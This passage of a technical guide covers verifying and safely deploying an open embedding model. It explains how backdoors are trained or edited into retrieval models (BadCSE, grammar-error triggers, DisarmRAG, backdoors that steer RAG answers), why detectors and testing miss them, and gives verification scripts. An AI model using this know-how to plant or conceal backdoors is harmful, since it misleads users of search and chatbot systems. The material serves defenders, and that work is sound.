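For now, then, a user of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has no publisher's signature to verify, only the team's own.

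### Signed commits on the Hub

The Hub supports signed commits, which are easy to confuse with signed models. Git lets people put any name and email address in a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of someone who commits as Elon Musk and gets a link to his profile. The Hub checks that the uploader has write access to the repository, but not that the uploader is the author named in the commit. Authors can prove their identity by signing the commit with GPG, an older signing program.

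A signature on a commit indirectly covers the whole model, because the commit contains hashes that lead to every file in that version. But someone who signs a commit that only corrects README.md also signs the weights, probably without looking at them. The signature also depends on SHA-1, which has weaknesses.

The main practical difference is that a commit signature is stored in the Git history, while an OMS signature is an ordinary file that can be copied with the model to a mirror, a server or a USB stick. Someone who downloads a model with Sentence Transformers gets the files but not the signed commit, so they can't verify the commit signature. To do that, they have to clone the repository with Git, get the author's GPG key from a trustworthy source and run `git verify-commit`.

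### Provenance records

A publisher can also sign statements about how it made a model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. For an embedding model they might look like this:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Integrity | This folder has this digest |
| Provenance | This training script made the model from these datasets |
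| Property | The model achieved this score on this search benchmark |

In each case, the signature shows who made the claim. The user decides whether to trust that person or organization, then checks the signature before relying on the claim.

Provenance records are most useful when a component used to build a model turns out to be compromised. If researchers found planted text in one of the datasets used to train all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a company with provenance records for all its models could search the records for that dataset's digest and find every affected model. Without them, it would have to rely on model cards, which may name a dataset without saying which version the publisher used.

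Signatures can connect a converted model to its source. For an 8-bit ONNX version, a signed record could include the digest of model.safetensors, the conversion program and the digest of the result. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels. The first level is a plain signature on the model. At the third, a company has detailed records and software that uses them to enforce rules, such as refusing models trained on unapproved data.

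Inside a company, different teams could add their own records. In ralphbean's example, a security team signs a model after checking it, a quality team signs its test results, and the production server loads the model only if both signatures are present. The server needs an explicit rule requiring both signatures, because an attacker could delete one of the records without breaking the model's own signature.

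All of these records can be false. Google (2025) notes that its guarantee for signed models assumes a trustworthy training system. An attacker who controls that system can make it sign an accurate record of the wrong model or a false record of how the model was made. The first batch of malicious Ultralytics releases carried valid records. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature protects the download but would not reveal earlier changes to the model.

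CoSAI says users can respond to false claims by no longer trusting whoever made them. This is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect, but it does little against someone who can publish the next model under a new account.

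## Altered weights that contain no code

A signed model in safetensors format, with no custom code, can still return vectors that an attacker chose. The format accepts any weights, including those that encode a backdoor. A backdoored embedding model returns a vector that suits the attacker when a text contains the trigger, such as a rare word, and returns nearly the same vectors as the original model for all other texts.

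### How training creates a backdoor

Most embedding models learn by contrastive training. Each example consists of a text, a partner with a related meaning, and some unrelated texts. Training adjusts the weights to make the text's vector more similar to its partner's and less similar to the others. For a text q with partner p, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log( e^(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ e^(s(q, d)/τ) )

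Here s is the cosine similarity, the sum covers the partner and the unrelated texts, and τ is a small fixed number that controls how much a difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose τ is 0.05 and there is one unrelated text. If the partner scores 0.8 and the unrelated text 0.6, the loss is about 0.02, so training changes the weights little. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 4.02, and training changes the weights much more to correct the error.

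The formula works the same way whoever picks the partners. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair text containing the trigger with an unrelated target text. Training then moves the embeddings of texts with the trigger towards the target's embedding. The ordinary examples stay in the training data and keep the embeddings of other texts roughly unchanged.

A backdoor can drastically change a search engine's results. Suppose a shop's help site has three pages, each represented by an invented two-number vector, and a customer searches for "parcel arrived broken". The clean model gives the query the vector (1, 0), and the backdoored model gives it (0.9992, 0.04). Adding the trigger to the query changes the backdoored model's vector to (0.28, 0.96).

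| Page | Vector | Clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a damaged item | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Delivery times | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The attacker's chosen page | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Both models rank the pages in the same order unless the trigger is present. The trigger makes the altered model move the attacker's page from last place to first and the page the customer needs to last.

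### BadCSE

In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) presented BadCSE, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on sentence embeddings from contrastive training. They further trained BERT, a widely used language model with 110 million weights, on clean and poisoned sentences. Each poisoned sentence had a rare string such as "cf" or "tq" at a random position, and the poisoned set was 10% the size of the clean set.

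The targeted version of BadCSE pairs every triggered sentence with the same line of praise for a documentary. The non-targeted version trains the model to give a triggered sentence the exact opposite of its normal vector.

The attack had little effect on performance with ordinary sentences. On STS-B, a benchmark that compares a model's similarity scores with human ratings, the best targeted model scored 86.09, against 86.31 for a clean model. On SICK-R, another benchmark, it scored slightly higher than the clean model. When the researchers put a trigger into one sentence of each STS-B pair, the non-targeted model's score fell to −82.21, so it tended to rate pairs as dissimilar when people considered them similar.

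Chen and colleagues report a 97.70% success rate for the targeted attack, which is the average of its results on two benchmarks (97.34 and 98.05), not the share of sentences on which it worked. The paper defines these results in one place as the similarity between the triggered text and the target, and in another as a rank correlation with human labels. The second definition can't be right as written, because a rank correlation needs labels that vary and every pair in that test has the same label. The results more likely mean that the vectors of triggered sentences were very close to the target's vector.

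The claim that the backdoor survives further training also needs qualifying. Chen and colleagues trained only small classifiers on top of the finished embeddings and left the embedding model unchanged, so the experiment could not have removed the backdoor. Triggered texts received the target's label 91.2% of the time on average across six tasks, but only 57% of the time on a task where the documentary line was a borderline case. Still, many teams use embeddings this way, without retraining the model.

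### Grammar errors as triggers

Users can set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger is something they commonly type, rather than a strange word only the attacker would use. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used ordinary grammar mistakes as the trigger. They collected 27 types of error from student essays and added such errors to 20% of a search model's training examples, in both the question and the passage that answers it. The answers stayed correct, but the model learned a false pattern, that a question with mistakes belongs with a passage with mistakes.

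The attack also required access to the documents. To represent the attacker's texts, the researchers put errors into 10,000 (0.048%) of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the search collection. At least one of these passages appeared in the top five results for 8.8% to 52.2% of questions that contained errors, depending on the dataset, and for 0.3% to 1.5% of questions without errors.

The attack's success depended heavily on a training choice that the attacker might not control. Developers often train search models on "hard negatives", passages that share words with the question but don't answer it. When Long and colleagues used only hard negatives as the unrelated texts, success on one dataset rose from 12.5% to 59.9%. But the attacker's passages also appeared for 14.5% of error-free questions, which someone would probably notice.

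In this attack, an honest developer who trains on data from the web could release a backdoored model without knowing it.

### Backdoored search models in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks target finished models and need far less data. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of Contriever, Meta's search model, so that one chosen question would retrieve an instruction telling the chatbot to trust its sources. Combined with false passages planted in the document collection, the edit made GPT-4o mini give the attacker's answer 94% of the time on one dataset. Preparing the edit for one question took under six minutes, and applying it took about 2.5 seconds.

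With one target question, the edit barely affected ordinary searches, and most of Contriever's benchmark scores changed by less than one percentage point. The edit was easier to notice with more target questions or a different model. With 25 target questions, some scores fell by three to five points, and GTE, another embedding model, lost up to 3.5 points.

More recent models are vulnerable too. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) describes how editing a very small number of weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, two popular embedding models, pushed chosen passages into the top five results. The edits could persist through further training. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) considers coding assistants, where a poisoned search model from a public hub could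 give developers vulnerable code to copy.

These attacks all assume that the attacker can add documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) removed that requirement in *Backdoor in the Loop*. They backdoored two embedding models, Contriever and a version of E5, without changing the document collection. A language model then answered each question by searching Wikipedia several times. Their main measure, F1, is the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one.

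| E5 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5 |
| Backdoored model, ordinary questions | 54.0 |
| Backdoored model, questions with the trigger word "author" | 25.6 |

In another version, the trigger made the model retrieve the existing Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question. The article appeared in the top three results for at least 99.9% of triggered questions. When asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, the system answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name mentioned in the article. The altered model also retrieved the article for 1.8% to 2.7% of ordinary questions, whereas the original model had never retrieved it.

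Further training didn't remove the backdoors from these models. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored E5 on clean data for up to 30 passes. In some runs, they first deleted the smallest 30% of weights in many of its layers. In the best results on HotpotQA, triggered questions still scored about 25.5.

Researchers built all of these backdoors, and none of the papers reports one in an embedding model in public use.

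### Changed after publication, or published that way

Checking a model against a trusted digest or signature exposes a backdoor added after the publisher released it, even one as hard to notice in the model's behaviour as the DisarmRAG edit.

If the publisher released the model with the backdoor already inside, through malice or by training on poisoned data, both checks pass.

Fine-tuned copies carry this risk too, because whoever fine-tuned them could have added a backdoor before release. Dai and colleagues list community versions of BGE-M3 on the Hub, including a Korean one with 85,492 downloads and several for legal texts. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so the original's digest can't be used to check them.

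*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing* recommends checking a model's origin, integrity and behaviour before deployment. The behavioural check is needed to catch altered weights that pass the other two checks, and it is the hardest of the three to do well.

### The reference-vector test

The simplest behavioural check is to encode a fixed set of sentences and compare the results with vectors saved from a trusted copy. Unlike a digest check, this tests the whole path from text to vector, including the library version and the hardware.

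The test needs a tolerance because two correct runs rarely give identical numbers. Computers round after each calculation, and different processors add the same numbers in different orders. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, while the common 16-bit format carries about three. An entry in a unit-length vector of 384 numbers is typically around 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.0001 per entry is a reasonable first guess for 32-bit runs, and 16-bit runs will need a looser one. The team can replace this guess with a measured value by running the trusted copy on every type of machine it uses, with different batch sizes, and setting the tolerance a few times above the largest difference it finds.

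```python
import json
from pathlib import Path

import numpy as np
from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

sentences = json.loads(Path("test-sentences.json").read_text(encoding="utf-8"))
expected = np.load("reference-vectors.npy", allow_pickle=False)

model = SentenceTransformer("models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2", local_files_only=True)
found = model.encode(sentences)

if found.shape != expected.shape:
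    raise SystemExit("Wrong number or size of vectors")
difference = np.abs(found - expected).max()
if not difference <= 0.0001:
    raise SystemExit(f"Vectors differ by up to {difference}")
```

The last condition is worded awkwardly so that it catches NaN outputs. If the model returns NaN, the more natural "if difference > 0.0001" would evaluate to false, and the broken model would pass.

The code compares individual entries because small errors barely change cosine similarity. If all 384 entries of a unit-length vector are off by 0.001, ten times the tolerance, the cosine similarity is still about 0.9998.

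A wrong model or pooling method fails the test by a wide margin. In the earlier example with three tokens, the mean-pooled and CLS-pooled vectors, scaled to length 1, are (0.45, 0.89) and (1, 0), so their second entries differ by 0.89. Other faults show up only if the sentences happen to exercise them:

| Change | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|
| A different model that also returns 384 numbers | Yes, on practically any sentence |
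| CLS pooling instead of mean pooling | Yes, on practically any sentence |
| Normalize removed | Yes, but a test of cosine similarity would miss it |
| A default prompt added | Yes |
| Length limit cut from 256 tokens to 16 | Only if a test text is longer than the new limit |
| "approved" and "rejected" swapped in the tokenizer | Only if a test text contains one of them |
| A backdoor with a secret trigger | Only if a test text contains the trigger, or the backdoor also disturbs ordinary vectors |

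A team can improve its coverage with a small number of texts. The tokenizer of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 30,522 tokens, so about 150 texts of 200 tokens each could include nearly all of them. These texts can be nonsense because the test only checks whether the two copies agree on them. A few long documents and some text in other languages would cover the length limit and unusual characters.

The test may also catch some backdoors even when none of the test texts contain the trigger. Editing weights that every text passes through tends to move every vector a little. Benchmarks can miss this because they measure the order of search results, which often stays the same when vectors shift slightly. Dai and colleagues compared their method with an older attack, TrojanRAG, which raised the model's score by 7.2 points on the dataset it was trained on and lowered it by 4.2 on another. Their own edit changed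 scores much less, but it changed them on most datasets, so the vectors of some ordinary texts must have moved. Comparing vectors with a tight tolerance might have revealed that.

An attacker can change only a rare token's row in the table of starting vectors. Texts without that token never use the row, so their vectors stay exactly the same.

The reference vectors also have to come from a clean copy of the model. If the published model already had the backdoor, those vectors were computed with it, and the test passes even on a sentence with the trigger.

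### Why testing misses secret triggers

Suppose a team has a clean reference and draws n test sentences independently at random from real text. If a fraction p of the sentences in such text contain the trigger, each test sentence lacks it with probability 1 − p, and all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n.

Xu and colleagues report two real values of p. The word "author" appears in 0.8% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% of the multi-step questions in MuSiQue. The last row below uses an invented trigger that appears in one text in a million.

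| Trigger | p | 100 tests all miss | 1,000 tests all miss | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "author" in MuSiQue | 0.03 | 4.8% | Almost never | 99 |
| "author" in TriviaQA | 0.008 | 44.8% | 0.03% | 373 |
| A rare phrase | 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | About 3 million |

A secret phrase therefore suits an attacker better than a common trigger, which is harder to keep hidden and which users may set off before the attacker does.

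The formula applies only if the test sentences resemble real traffic. If an engineer writes 200 grammatically correct sentences, p for the grammar-error trigger is zero, and adding more like them won't help. Old search logs are a better source, if they don't expose private data.

A team without a clean reference can still look for one kind of trigger, the kind used in a targeted backdoor, which gives unrelated sentences similar vectors. The team could insert each token of the vocabulary into ten unrelated sentences and check whether their vectors become similar. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, that takes 305,220 encodings, or about five minutes at 1,000 a second. This would probably have exposed BadCSE's trigger, "cf". But if the trigger is a pair of tokens that must both appear, checking every pair takes 54 days at that speed, and if it is a set of three, about 1,500 years.

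### Detectors

Some tools look for signs of a backdoor without trying to guess the trigger. Xu and colleagues adapted seven of them to search models and measured how well each separated triggered questions from ordinary ones. In the table, 50 is perfect separation and 0 is no better than chance. The last column gives results for the same attack after extra training designed to hide it.

| Detector | What it examines | Plain backdoor | Hidden backdoor |
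|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | The main direction in which the vectors vary | 46.5 | 29.3 |
| TopK Instability | Changes in the search results when a harmless word is added | 44.6 | 14.7 |
| Activation Clustering | Separate groups among the vectors | 41.2 | 23.8 |
| PICCOLO | Words close to an artificial trigger that the tool constructs | 40.0 | 21.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | The same, in separate runs | 38.2 | 19.4 |
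| STRIP | Search results for mixtures of two questions | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| RAP | Movement of the vector when a harmless word is added | 11.4 | 10.9 |

Several tools did very well against the plain backdoor, but every one did worse against the hidden version. Even the good scores are hard to use before deployment. The tools rank questions by suspicion, and some question will rank first even in a clean model, so a team can't tell from the ranking whether its model has a backdoor. The PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse adaptations also need a clean reference model, and a team that has a clean copy of the same model could deploy that instead.

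Other tools test the model itself. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) is the closest to embedding models because it examines the text encoder of models that connect text with images. It inserts an artificial vector at the start of many texts and adjusts the vector until the texts produce similar outputs, as they would with a targeted backdoor. Clean models can also contain features that have this effect, so the tool has to distinguish these from backdoors.

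Two recent methods for chatbot-style language models are promising but untested on embedding models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that its detector ranked the trigger's topic far above a random baseline in all eight backdoored models it examined. The detector often flagged related topics too. For example, when the trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, it flagged both Harry Potter and obsessions with other fictional worlds.

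*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. The method can often rank one of the trigger's tokens first among 49,152 candidates. But an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal it relies on during training, without weakening the backdoor.

Dai and colleagues similarly saw almost no difference when they compared summary statistics of the layers they had edited with those of the original layers. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones would have shown the edit at once, but anyone who has the original can compare digests instead.

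### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Even better detectors might not find some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their results depend on what the person looking for the backdoor can see.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from someone who can only run the model. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the altered model behaves differently would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that some secure signature method exists, so doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves don't undermine it. However, users of open models can read the weights and might notice the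 added component.

The 2022 proofs cover much less when people can see everything. They apply to two simple kinds of network, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these networks have a single layer, with weights drawn from a known random distribution. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has six layers of trained weights, so the proofs don't apply to it.

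Later work has removed some of these limits. One extension covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to build a backdoor into a many-layered network whose weights are public. "Statistically undetectable" means that clean and backdoored models are so alike as a group that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart.

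*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can do through training data alone. It considers an attacker who supplies labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognizing triggers. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it in the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In tests on four language models, the attacker's model followed an easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a hard rule, neither did better than chance.

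This mainly helps investigators, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a team could collect after an attack but seldom has before deployment. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, which anyone who uploads a model can do.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. A publisher could prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data, with random numbers it did not choose. The proof would require much more computation than ordinary training, and it would not help if the agreed data were poisoned.

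## Checking one model from download to deployment

A team that wants all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in its search service can combine the preceding checks into one routine. The routine needs a review machine that can reach the Hub but holds no passwords or tokens, and a production server that can't reach the Hub. The commands below are for Linux, with sentence-transformers 6.3.0, released on November 11, 2026, and huggingface-hub 1.25.1, which supplies the hf command.

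| Step | Pass condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher and commit | The account is the real one and the commit is on its main branch | Stop and find the right name or commit |
| Download the named files | All ten files arrive | Retry once in an empty folder, then check the commit |
| Compare the file list and settings | No extra files and no custom code | Delete the folder and find out where the extra item came from |
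| Scan | No findings and no errors | Leave the file unopened and investigate, or choose another model |
| Compare digests and save a manifest | Every digest matches the Hub's record | Keep the files and investigate the mismatch |
| Verify the signature, if the publisher signs | The signature is valid and comes from the expected signer | Reject the model, even if everything else passes |
| Load in isolation and run reference sentences | 384 numbers per text and the expected scores | Reject the model; if code may have run, treat it as an attack |
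| Copy to internal storage | The copy matches the manifest | Delete the copy and check the storage |

### The publisher and the commit

The team checks on the Hub's website that the account is sentence-transformers, then picks a commit. Two outside projects that repackage this model have recorded the commits they used. KitsuMate's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ONNX* lists 1110a243fdf4706b3f48f1d95db1a4f5529b4d41, and RetrievalKit lists c9745ed1d9f207416be6d2e6f8de32d1f16199bf. Either commit is suitable if it is on the main branch. The commands here use the RetrievalKit commit.

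A hash from someone else's page needs checking because the Hub keeps proposed edits in the same repository as accepted ones. The proposal to raise this model's length limit, for example, also changes its pooling settings. In Hugging Face's listing of that proposal, the edited sentence_bert_config.json has a "Safe" label. A stranger's edit can therefore have a full commit hash under the publisher's name without the publisher ever having accepted it. This script looks for the commit in the history of the main branch:

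```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

commit = "c9745ed1d9f207416be6d2e6f8de32d1f16199bf"
history = HfApi().list_repo_commits("sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2")
if commit not in {entry.commit_id for entry in history}:
    raise SystemExit("This commit is not on the main branch")
```

### Ten files and nothing else

The repository also contains a pickle, a training script and several other versions of the weights. Listing the files to download is safer than listing the ones to leave out, since a filter lets through any file type that nobody thought of. The team saves this list as files.txt:

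```text
1_Pooling/config.json
config.json
config_sentence_transformers.json
model.safetensors
modules.json
sentence_bert_config.json
special_tokens_map.json
tokenizer.json
tokenizer_config.json
vocab.txt
```

The same list controls the download and the check afterwards:

```bash
REPO=sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2
COMMIT=c9745ed1d9f207416be6d2e6f8de32d1f16199bf

hf download "$REPO" $(cat files.txt) \
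  --revision "$COMMIT" --local-dir incoming/minilm
rm -r incoming/minilm/.cache

find incoming/minilm ! -type d -printf '%P\n' \
  | LC_ALL=C sort | diff files.txt -
```

If the folder is right, the last command prints nothing. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, adding --dry-run to the download command lists the files and their sizes without fetching them. The weights should be about 90.9 megabytes, so you could spot a 10-kilobyte file under that name before downloading it.

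The team then runs the earlier settings check on this folder, which rejects any custom step in modules.json and any auto_map entry.

### The scan, the digests and the signature

```bash
modelscan -p incoming/minilm --show-skipped

hf cache verify "$REPO" --revision "$COMMIT" \
  --local-dir incoming/minilm --fail-on-extra-files

sha256sum incoming/minilm/model.safetensors
```

ModelScan will probably skip all ten files because none is in a format it reads. It then exits with code 3, meaning it found nothing it could scan. An automated script should accept that code for this folder and stop on 1 (a finding) or 2 (an error). The scan is still worth keeping in case someone later adds a pickle to files.txt.

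The hf command compares the files with the Hub's own record. For a second opinion on the weights, the team can look at copies that other people uploaded. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 / model.safetensors*, the page for a copy by a user called wallies, gives this SHA-256 digest:

```text
53aa51172d142c89d9012cce15ae4d6cc0ca6895895114379cacb4fab128d9db
```

Hugging Face shows the same digest for a copy by another user, yosuaw. If the team's file matches too, an attacker who recently replaced the publisher's weights would have had to replace both copies. The match covers only the weights, and it wouldn't help against an intruder who controls the Hub, which hosts all three. A different digest would be a reason to find out when and why the file changed.

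The team now saves a manifest of the folder with make_manifest, the function from the section on checksums, and commits it to the repository that holds its deployment scripts. When the team reviews the same model commit again, it compares the files with that manifest instead of saving a new one.

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has no publisher's signature to verify. For a model that does, the expected signer should come from outside the Hub. IBM's *Signature verification*, for instance, is a page on the company's own website with a command that names Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the signer. IBM's instructions require a complete, unmodified copy of the repository, so the signature check has to come before the team removes any files.

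### The first load

Everything up to here has only read or hashed the files. Loading is the first step in which a flaw in the libraries could let the model run code, so it happens in a container with no network and no credentials. The script check.py runs three sentences whose scores the library's developers have published:

```python
import numpy as np
from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

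model = SentenceTransformer(
    "/model", local_files_only=True, trust_remote_code=False
)
v = model.encode([
    "The weather is lovely today.",
    "It's so sunny outside!",
    "He drove to the stadium.",
])
if v.shape != (3, 384):
    raise SystemExit("Wrong number or size of vectors")

found = [v[0] @ v[1], v[0] @ v[2], v[1] @ v[2]]
if not np.allclose(found, [0.6660, 0.1046, 0.1411], atol=0.001):
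    raise SystemExit(f"Unexpected scores: {found}")
```

The script uses plain dot products, so it also fails if the Normalize step is missing. A mix-up with another model is easy to see because the scores differ. For the same sentences, Sentence Transformers gives 0.6817, 0.0492 and 0.0421 with all-mpnet-base-v2, a larger model that returns 768 numbers per sentence.

The team builds a container image called model-check beforehand, with sentence-transformers 6.3.0, PyTorch 2.10.0 or later and a current version of Transformers. It then runs the script:

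```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 65534:65534 --memory 2g \
  --env HOME=/tmp --env HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/incoming/minilm",dst=/model,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/check.py",dst=/check.py,readonly \
  model-check python /check.py
```

The container is still necessary with trust_remote_code=False, because in the LightGlue flaw that TuxCare describes, a model's own config.json could override that setting. Code can also escape a container, as one version from the Qwen2 attacker did, so a disposable virtual machine is safer for a model from an unknown account.

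Three sentences can't test the whole vocabulary, so if they pass, the team runs the longer set of reference texts in the same container and saves the vectors for later comparisons.

The application that uses the model may apply its own settings. The documentation for LanceDB, a vector database, describes a wrapper that by default uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and sets trust_remote_code to True, although the model has never needed it. The equivalent setting in Llama Stack defaults to False. A team should set this option explicitly in any wrapper it uses.

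### Internal storage

The approved files go into a new folder named after the commit:

```bash
DEST=/srv/models/minilm-c9745ed1
cp -r incoming/minilm "$DEST"
chmod -R a-w "$DEST"
```

The chmod command mainly prevents accidental changes, because the folder's owner can restore write permission. To protect against deliberate changes, the team lets only a release account write to /srv/models and gives the production servers a read-only mount. The team makes a new manifest of the copy and compares it with the saved manifest. It never overwrites an approved folder, but puts each new version in a new folder and keeps the old one in case it has to go back.

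### Why the order matters

Each step limits what can go wrong in the next. The file list removes pickle files before any program can open them. The manifest is saved before the first load so that it describes the files as downloaded, even if loading them runs code that rewrites the folder. Copying comes last so that a partly checked model never reaches the trusted storage that production servers use.

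Whatever order the checks run in, there is a delay between checking a file and loading it. If the team checks the folder at 9:00, someone edits the pooling settings at 9:05, and the service loads the model at 9:10, the service runs a model that nobody checked, even though every check passed. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and again just before loading it from disk into memory.

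In this start-up script for the service, manifest.py is the file that contains make_manifest:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path
from manifest import make_manifest

approved = json.loads(Path("/etc/models/minilm.json").read_text())
if make_manifest("/model") != approved:
    raise SystemExit("Model does not match the approved manifest")

from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

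model = SentenceTransformer(
    "/model", local_files_only=True, trust_remote_code=False
)
```

This shortens the delay from ten minutes to perhaps a second. The read-only mount keeps the service and other programs on the server from changing the file during that second. It also protects the model afterwards, because the safetensors library can map a file into memory instead of reading it all at once, in which case a later edit to the file might still affect the running model.

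Someone with write access to the central storage could still change a file in that second. If that risk matters, the service can copy the folder to private temporary storage, check the copy and load it from there. For a 90.9-megabyte model, this adds very little overhead.

In offline mode, if a setting refers to something on the Hub that isn't in the folder, the library stops with an error instead of downloading it. The administrator should set HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 in the service's configuration, not in its Python code, because the download library reads the variable when a program first imports the library. Blocking outgoing connections at the firewall also stops downloads by code that ignores the variable.

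### A model that needs custom code

Some models can't pass the file list because they come with Python files. The team then has to choose among these options:

| Choice | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use another model | New tests of search quality, and perhaps worse results | None from custom code |
| Upgrade to a library version with built-in support | An upgrade and a comparison of old and new vectors | None from custom code |
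| Read the code, freeze it and run it in its own process | A careful reading of every new version, and repairs when the libraries change | The reader may miss something |
| Turn on the flag without reading the code | Almost nothing at first | Whatever is in the code runs with the service's permissions |

Upgrading is the good option that takes the least work when an upgrade is available, as it now is for nomic-embed-text-v1.5. Otherwise, I expect most small teams would be better off with another model, because they could manage to read the code once but would have to keep reading every update.

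If a team keeps the model, it adds the Python files to files.txt so that the manifest covers them, and moves any code from a second repository into the folder.

The service must then set trust_remote_code=True, because Sentence Transformers requires the flag for custom steps even in a local folder. Transformers copies custom code into a cache, normally ~/.cache/huggingface/modules, and imports it from there, so the read-only mount no longer covers everything that runs. Giving the process an empty, private cache each time it starts keeps out files an attacker may have left through the flaw CERT/CC reported.

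### A model published only as a pickle

The team can look for a safetensors version from the same publisher, choose another model, or convert the pickle itself. Loading the pickle in production takes the least work, but each server then depends on PyTorch's restricted loader every time it starts.

Before converting, the team should look at the pickle's imports. Hugging Face lists four for the pickle of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which make a useful picture of a normal file:

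- collections.OrderedDict
- torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2
- torch.FloatStorage
- torch.LongStorage

The conversion runs in a disposable virtual machine without network access or credentials:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load(
    "pytorch_model.bin", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True
)
save_file(
    {name: tensor.clone().contiguous() for name, tensor in weights.items()},
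    "model.safetensors",
    metadata={"format": "pt"},
)
```

If the restricted loader rejects the file, the team should check which function the error message lists before allowing any. Setting `weights_only=False` to get past the error would defeat the purpose of the conversion.

The publisher has never seen the new file's digest, so the team records the pickle's digest, the PyTorch version and the digest of the result. It then deletes the pickle and runs the rest of the routine on the converted folder. The team must now maintain its own version of the model and repeat the conversion for every update.

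### Updates and the vector index

The team reviews each new commit as a new model, following the same steps and storing it in its own folder. The team also has to decide whether its existing index, the stored vectors of all its documents, still works with the new commit.

Two good models can be incompatible. Suppose the old model gives a page about refunds the vector (1, 0) and a page about delivery (0, 1). The new model gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The similarity between the pages is 0 in both models, so a test of the new model alone would find nothing wrong. But a customer's question about refunds now gets the vector (0, 1), which scores 0 against the old model's stored vector for the refunds page and 1 against its stored vector for the delivery page.

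Running the reference texts through both versions shows whether the new commit changes the vectors. Some commits, such as Aarsen's tokenizer change for version 5 of Transformers, may well leave every vector the same. If all the vectors match within the tolerance, the team can keep its index; otherwise it has to embed every document again. The test is also worth running after an upgrade of Sentence Transformers, Transformers or PyTorch, even when the model's files haven't changed.

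Embedding 10 million documents at 1,000 a second takes just under three hours. The new vectors take up about 15.4 gigabytes (10 million × 384 numbers × 4 bytes), and the team needs room for both the old and new sets until it switches over. The service should change the model and the index in the same step. Storing the manifest's digest with the index lets the service stop at startup if the model and index don't match.

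### After a mismatch

If a check fails, the team should stop the service from loading the folder, keep a copy of it, and see which files differ before downloading the model again, because a new download destroys the evidence.

Many causes of a mismatch are harmless. A download may have stopped early, a colleague may have put a new version in the wrong folder, or Git on a Windows machine may have changed the line endings in the JSON files. Downloading the pinned commit on a different machine shows whether the fault is in the team's copy or at the source. If the fresh download matches the manifest, someone or something changed the local copy, and the team should check every other model in the same storage.

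Bad vectors from an altered embedding model stay in the index even after the team restores the right files. The team should use the log of start-up checks to find when the model last passed, then re-embed everything the service has added since then.

### After a malicious load

If loading a model may have run hostile code, the team should assume the code read everything the process could read, even if the load ended in an error.

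1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on if someone will examine its memory.
2. From a different machine, cancel and replace every credential the process could reach. These include Hugging Face tokens, cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens.
3. Check what the old credentials could change, and look for changes. If a token could write to the team's own repositories on the Hub, compare those models with earlier manifests.
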